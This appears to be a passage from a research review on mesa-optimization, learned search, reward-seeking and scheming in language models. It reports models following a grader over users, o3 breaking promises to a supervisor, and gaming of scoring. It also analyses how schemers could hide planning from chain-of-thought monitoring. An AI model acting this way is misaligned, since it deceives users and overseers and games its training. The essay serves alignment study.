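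Letting copies of a model share notes could matter more than letting each copy keep its own. A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* imagines a model from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI progress. Developers first train the model to reason in hidden states without letting its copies exchange memos or chains of thought, then allow them to do so. Many copies would then add to the same store of knowledge, as people do through culture. This could continue for months without any weight updates, so the number of inner steps per outer step would have no fixed limit.

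If Kulveit is right about culture, the total amount of stored text may also be a poor guide to what happens. Agents might share notes for a long time with modest results, until some found a way of working that made everyone's notes much more useful. Neither Pope's arithmetic nor the estimate above can rule this out.

### Answers that become training data

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that language models could not learn autonomously. He observed that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data. AlphaZero kept improving by playing against itself. Language models could do clever things with the text in their context, but nobody knew how to keep improving their weights in this way. Byrnes thought that a method for doing so could lead to very fast progress, as self-play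 had for AlphaZero, which became superhuman within days.

Another commenter replied that retrieval (looking up stored text) and chain of thought mostly solved this already. Byrnes answered that changing the weights can do things that adding text to the context can't. As an analogy, he said that nothing a person could see or hear in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch. A third commenter was less convinced that retrieval and chain of thought were nearly enough, but thought developers could usually train a model on what it had worked out during inference.

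Developers now routinely do this for mathematics and programming by letting a model search for answers, checking them, and training on the ones that pass. Byrnes was therefore right that the ability was missing and would probably arrive. So far, the resulting progress has come over months and years, through successive models, which is slower than AlphaZero's rise but still fast.

Pope expected this kind of learning to work where a model can judge outputs better than it can produce them. For example, a won game or a valid proof is easier to recognize than to find. Training on the good attempts improves the model, but only as far as it can tell good attempts from bad ones. He also expected that models would have to run experiments and gather new data to get far in an unfamiliar field.

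Pope considers this one of two ways AI progress could still become very fast, the other being AI systems contributing to AI research. Mowshowitz responds that both closely resemble what humans did, since people also worked out how to teach one another and created better material for their children to learn from. He asks why research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if AI systems could do a human researcher's job much faster and in many copies. Pope answers that there is no comparable store of wasted learning for AI systems to start using.

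Mowshowitz is more convincing on how learning accumulates, because training a model on its own discoveries passes them on much as culture does. Pope is also right about the size of the reserve, but a small reserve limits only one source of fast progress. A feedback loop can speed up over many rounds even if each round starts with little stored up. Pope himself thinks that repeatedly training a model on its own data is riskier than changing its architecture, because the data influences its values more and because errors could build up from one round to the next.

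### How closely developers supervise the inner process

A commenter on Pope's post disputed the third condition, arguing that an inner optimizer wouldn't need to run entirely free. It might learn so much faster than the outer process that corrections would come too late, or find ways to make them ineffective. Pope replied that evolution never corrected people's learning during their lives, whereas developers can choose how often to check on a model and when to intervene.

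Mowshowitz thinks evolution exerted some control over culture. For example, religious communities that forbade members to have children stayed small. This control worked better when culture changed slowly. By analogy, supervision that works for a model writing 500 tokens may be too slow for a large group of agents that share notes.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the term "optimization slack" for how much an inner process can do before the outer process corrects it. Training that scores every short answer leaves little slack, while a system that selects its own training data could have a lot. Byrnes makes a similar point with a story about an intelligent designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. In the story, the designer's absence causes the trouble, whether or not learners die and start again.

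Reinforcement learning on long reasoning falls between these extremes. Developers may give only one reward after 100,000 tokens, but they can stop a rollout at any point and read the reasoning if it is in text. Using that text as a training signal is risky because a model that loses reward for bad reasoning may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing what it does. The reviewer who cited this kind of training as a difference from evolution also called optimizing the chain of thought a bad idea. Developers therefore have control that evolution lacked, but using it fully could make the reasoning less informative.

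### Closer comparisons and direct evidence

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to dog breeding. Breeders control the environment and choose which animals reproduce, much as developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. Dogs also turned out fairly well aligned with people. Breeding resembles the outer training process more closely than natural selection does, but the analogy is of little use for understanding inference compute, because no dog breed has accumulated a culture.

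*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that broad analogies like the one with human evolution have become mostly unnecessary. They may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now study trained AI systems directly. The paper likens predicting these systems' behavior from evolution to estimating a particular war's casualties from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people.

The direct evidence so far is mixed on whether learning accumulates within a chain of thought. QwQ's representations of the block puzzles improved as it wrote, but the model that Qu and colleagues tested often gained little from the later parts of its longest solutions. Neither result covers agents that work for weeks and keep their own notes, the case where the comparison with culture would matter most.

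## Whether the learned search serves a goal of its own

The standard a search uses to choose among candidates may come from outside the model. A reasoning model might look for the cheapest train journey when one user asks for it, and the most scenic when another user asks for that. It would be searching both times, but it wouldn't necessarily have any lasting preference about trains. Worries about mesa-optimizers mainly concern models whose search serves the same objective whatever people ask for.

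### Where the objective can come from

The table lists four possible sources of a search's objective, with an experiment that could help identify each one.

| Source | Example | Experiment | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A user asks for the cheapest train journey | Ask for the fastest journey instead | The model compares travel times instead of prices |
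| An external checker | A program keeps a proof that a proof checker accepts | Make the program keep the shortest accepted proof | A different proof wins, although the model's attempts stay the same |
| A learned sense of a good answer | The model drops a calculation that looks unpromising | Edit the activations that estimate its chance of success | The model drops good lines of reasoning or continues bad ones |
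| A stable goal in the weights | A coding agent tries to pass the tests whatever the user wants | Put the suspected goal in conflict with many different requests | The model keeps pursuing the goal, and finds new routes when the old ones stop working |

Several sources can guide the search at once. The user's request may set the target while the model's learned judgment determines which routes look worth exploring. In reinforcement learning, a checker that scores rollouts during training also shapes the judgments the model later makes without it.

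Changing the prompt can't reveal why a model follows prompts. If the prompt asks for fast journeys instead of cheap ones, a model that aims to help the user would switch, but so would a model that aims for a high score. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a situation in which the two aims lead to different actions.

### Retargeting a search

A search is retargetable if someone can give it a new objective without changing the rest of the system. Wentworth suggested finding the search inside a network and choosing its goal, which requires the search to be retargetable. In 2024, Thane Ruthenis and Rohin Shah discussed whether OpenAI's o-series reasoning models had made the idea more plausible.

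People had dismissed learned search as inefficient, but Ruthenis, like Wentworth, thought that objection applied only to brute-force search. He found it ironic that machine-learning researchers were now excited about spending enormous sums on what seemed to him to be exactly that kind. Such a search seemed to depend on an evaluator that people could easily swap, such as a theorem prover or the model's own judgment of how well a candidate met the target in the prompt. If so, people could redirect much of the system's abilities by changing one compact part.

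Shah stood by his 2022 efficiency argument and said he had long expected early powerful AI systems to be expensive to run. He saw "a world of difference" between getting better results by thinking longer and having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was uncertain about much later superintelligence. He agreed that people could redirect near-future systems through the prompt or the evaluator, but said this was already true of any chatbot. If people could still redirect superintelligence this way, he said, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

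Ruthenis is right that this gives people a lot of practical control. But Shah's distinction matters when a model has a hidden objective, because a new prompt would change the model's plan without changing what the plan is for. Swapping an external evaluator reliably changes which candidate wins, but the model still proposes the candidates. If all 100 programs a model writes cheat on the tests, no evaluator can pick one that doesn't.

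### Targets inside the activations

Researchers have found explicit targets inside language models, at least for single steps. According to *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), some attention heads carry an abstract representation of the next sub-goal when a model writes code. Moving this representation into another context made the model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language, using different tokens. The researchers could also translate the heads' output into words. This also worked outside programming, for example on the unstated rule behind a prompt's examples.

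This is a form of retargeting, but it replaces a step in the current task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes something similar in a model that moves through a grid toward a goal square. Probes recovered the goal's approximate location and plans several moves long. As the model reasoned, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next action. The task supplied the goal, so the result doesn't suggest that the model would look for goal squares outside this task.

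A learned sense of a good answer would be less tied to one task. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The probes could do this using less than 1% of the entries in the model's hidden state, even before the model had written anything. The researchers then set the most important 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

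| Test | Before | After zeroing in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science reasoning) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random entries barely changed the MATH500 score. The researchers also found entries that track changes in the expected result. For example, if a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 70%, these entries reflect a gain of 0.4. An outside program can use these entries to choose among partial solutions.

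The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the entries they zeroed overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the network for other reasons. A model could also predict success without having it as an objective, just as a student can know that an exam is going badly without caring about it. To test whether the estimate guides the model's search, researchers could raise it artificially during a flawed line of reasoning and see whether the model continues that line longer.

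### Capable systems without one clean goal

A model might pursue goals without having any single objective that researchers could find. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* predicted that training would produce systems with broad abilities that don't separate cleanly into an objective and the machinery for achieving it. People seem to be like this. Someone may want a family, then decide that public service would be more fulfilling, and most people never work out what their ultimate goal is.

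Another participant thought such a system could be dangerous because, even if it seemed to follow norms, an insight or something it read might make it strategic, as sometimes happens to people. The first commenter agreed that messy systems might be more dangerous than systems with a clean objective, and was only predicting what they would look like. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that the messy design would also be more efficient.

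Finding a plan inside a model doesn't show whether the model has a goal either. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that pre-training already produces a mesa-optimizer, because language models learn to make inferences from their context. A second participant preferred to call this "mesa-induction" and wasn't convinced by evidence of planning ahead, since a model can plan just to make better predictions. The first accepted the term, saying that he considered induction a restricted kind of optimization and hadn't meant to imply agency.

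The couplet about the carrot shows how planning can serve prediction. Poets choose rhymes in advance, so a model that predicts their lines well has to work out which rhyme is coming. One possible test is to prompt the model for more couplets from a collection of amateur verse in which, say, 30% don't rhyme. If the prompt makes the source clear, a model that only predicts should also fail to rhyme about 30% of the time, while one that pursues rhyme as a goal should fail less often.

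Reinforcement learning on results makes the predictive explanation less plausible, because it rewards a model for what its text achieves. But even a model trained only to predict could be dangerous. In a separate discussion, one participant said that an algorithm could still try to affect the world even if training had never selected it for its effects on the world, because how training selects an algorithm doesn't fully determine what the algorithm will do.

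### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more consistent

If a model's search served a stable goal that conflicted with its task, one might expect its errors to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent errors are by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

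Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. For example, if a coding agent passes a test in a share p of its attempts, then

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- incoherence = p

An agent that fails the test every time has an incoherence of zero. One that passes nine times out of ten has an incoherence of 90%, even though it fails much less often.

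The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on problems where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those problems also tended to be harder, so the researchers split attempts at the same problem into two halves by the length of reasoning or number of actions. Errors were less consistent in the half with longer reasoning or more actions, although both halves were about equally accurate.

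However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, not the cause of the incoherence. Another critic of the study suggested that the questions could produce the pattern, because a short argument may support only one or two of a question's answers, while longer arguments can make more of them look plausible.

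Larger models became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate each step of an optimizer minimizing a mathematical function. Adding parameters reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as larger models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

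In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM replies that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about models that can do a task but aim for something else. He also thinks the results on model size on balance suggest that larger models are more coherent. His main objection is to the definition of incoherence, under which a nearly perfect model could count as very incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

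One of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and said the team planned to revise it. His coauthor Sohl-Dickstein defended the approach, saying he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also criticizes the measure for combining failures that have different causes and remedies.

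The study's main limitation for detecting hidden goals is that it measures outcomes. Varied errors don't rule out a constant goal, since a chess player who always wants to win can lose in many different ways. A science question also gives a model with an unusual goal little reason to answer wrongly. The findings are still evidence against the simple view that a model's failures on hard tasks come mainly from competently pursuing something else.

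Extra inference compute can also reduce inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, so incoherence (variance as a share of total error) is 75%. Averaging four answers lowers it to 43%, and averaging 32 lowers it to 9%. If a model consistently aims for the wrong thing, combining many attempts would remove much of the noise but leave that tendency in place.

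### Training on results and the pursuit of reward

The strongest recent evidence of a stable aim concerns the pursuit of reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. In one example from the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

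Such examples are hard to interpret because a model may suspect a test. The researchers therefore changed its beliefs through training. They made two copies of each model and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

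grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when users prefer it

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The documents also need to describe users with the opposite preference, because otherwise a helpful model might assume that users wanted the grader's style. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

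Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning continued. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The researchers then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
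|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late version usually followed the grader's preference over its developer's. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

Training that encourages cheating strengthens this tendency. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But a model can cheat without seeking reward. It may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader.

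Evidence from other models points the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less exploitable environments differently, and that its unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering a model away from a similar representation made it play a game more fairly and give better answers, but lowered its score. Strong steering also changed how the model understood the game, which makes that result harder to interpret.

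In these findings, the models brought the same aim to different tasks, which goes beyond following a goal supplied by the prompt. But the findings don't establish a mesa-objective in the full sense. The tests measure whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, and a learned rule could produce that dependence as well as a search could. The researchers also limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. Their measure can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

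### The speed argument against hidden goals

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, calls a model a schemer if it does well in training in order to protect another goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he discusses an argument that training should select against schemers because they need extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that high reward now will help it gain power later. It also has to check whether it is time to act on its real goal, even though people may set traps for it. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must avoid getting caught.

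Carlsmith estimates the size of the first of these. Suppose a network can take 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to cooperate with training takes ten of them, or 0.1% of the compute available for the task. But a schemer may also have a simpler goal than a model that values honesty. By his conservative estimate, representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. He therefore guesses that a schemer loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from the simpler goal. He warns that other factors, such as the length of the scratchpad or when developers stop training, could outweigh both. His estimate also may not apply to models that have memory or can do the extra reasoning in parallel.

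Long reasoning weakens the argument considerably. A model with a 100,000-token budget might spend 100 tokens deciding to cooperate, which is again 0.1%. But what matters to training is how much reward those tokens would otherwise have earned. If returns are logarithmic and ten times as many tokens raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, the loss is

10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.004 percentage points

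With pass/fail rewards, distinguishing such a difference from chance would take hundreds of millions of rollouts. In an agent run of 100 million tokens, the same decision would take up a share of the tokens one thousandth as large. A model with persistent memory could also store its conclusion and skip the reasoning next time, although people might find the note.

Repeated checking takes up the same share of the budget however long the task is. If a model spends 50 of every 1,000 tokens looking for a chance to act on its hidden goal, it uses 5% of its budget, which under the same assumptions lowers its success rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A length penalty would also restore some of the pressure. At 0.00001 points per token, the penalty for the 100-token decision reduces reward as much as a 0.1-percentage-point drop in the success rate would, which is more than 20 times the reduction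 from lost compute.

Reading the chain of thought would still limit hidden reasoning, because a schemer would then have to do more of its planning inside forward passes, where an ordinary transformer has only thousands of steps before it must write a token. Carlsmith mentions readable scratchpads as one way to make scheming harder. But a forward pass takes the same compute whether or not the next token is difficult, so a model could use spare capacity on easy tokens to plan, with almost no loss of reward.

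Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that models will scheme that doesn't depend on how scarce compute is. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other to earn money for something else. The first may become better at it, because his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Similarly, training might favor models with heuristics aimed directly at the task over models that work out each time why the task serves a distant goal. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

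This does little to rule out ordinary reward-seeking. Thinking about what a grader will reward also takes compute, but it can raise the score. Claude Fable 5 earned less reward when Anthropic suppressed its representation of the grader, so training would tend to preserve that representation in that model.
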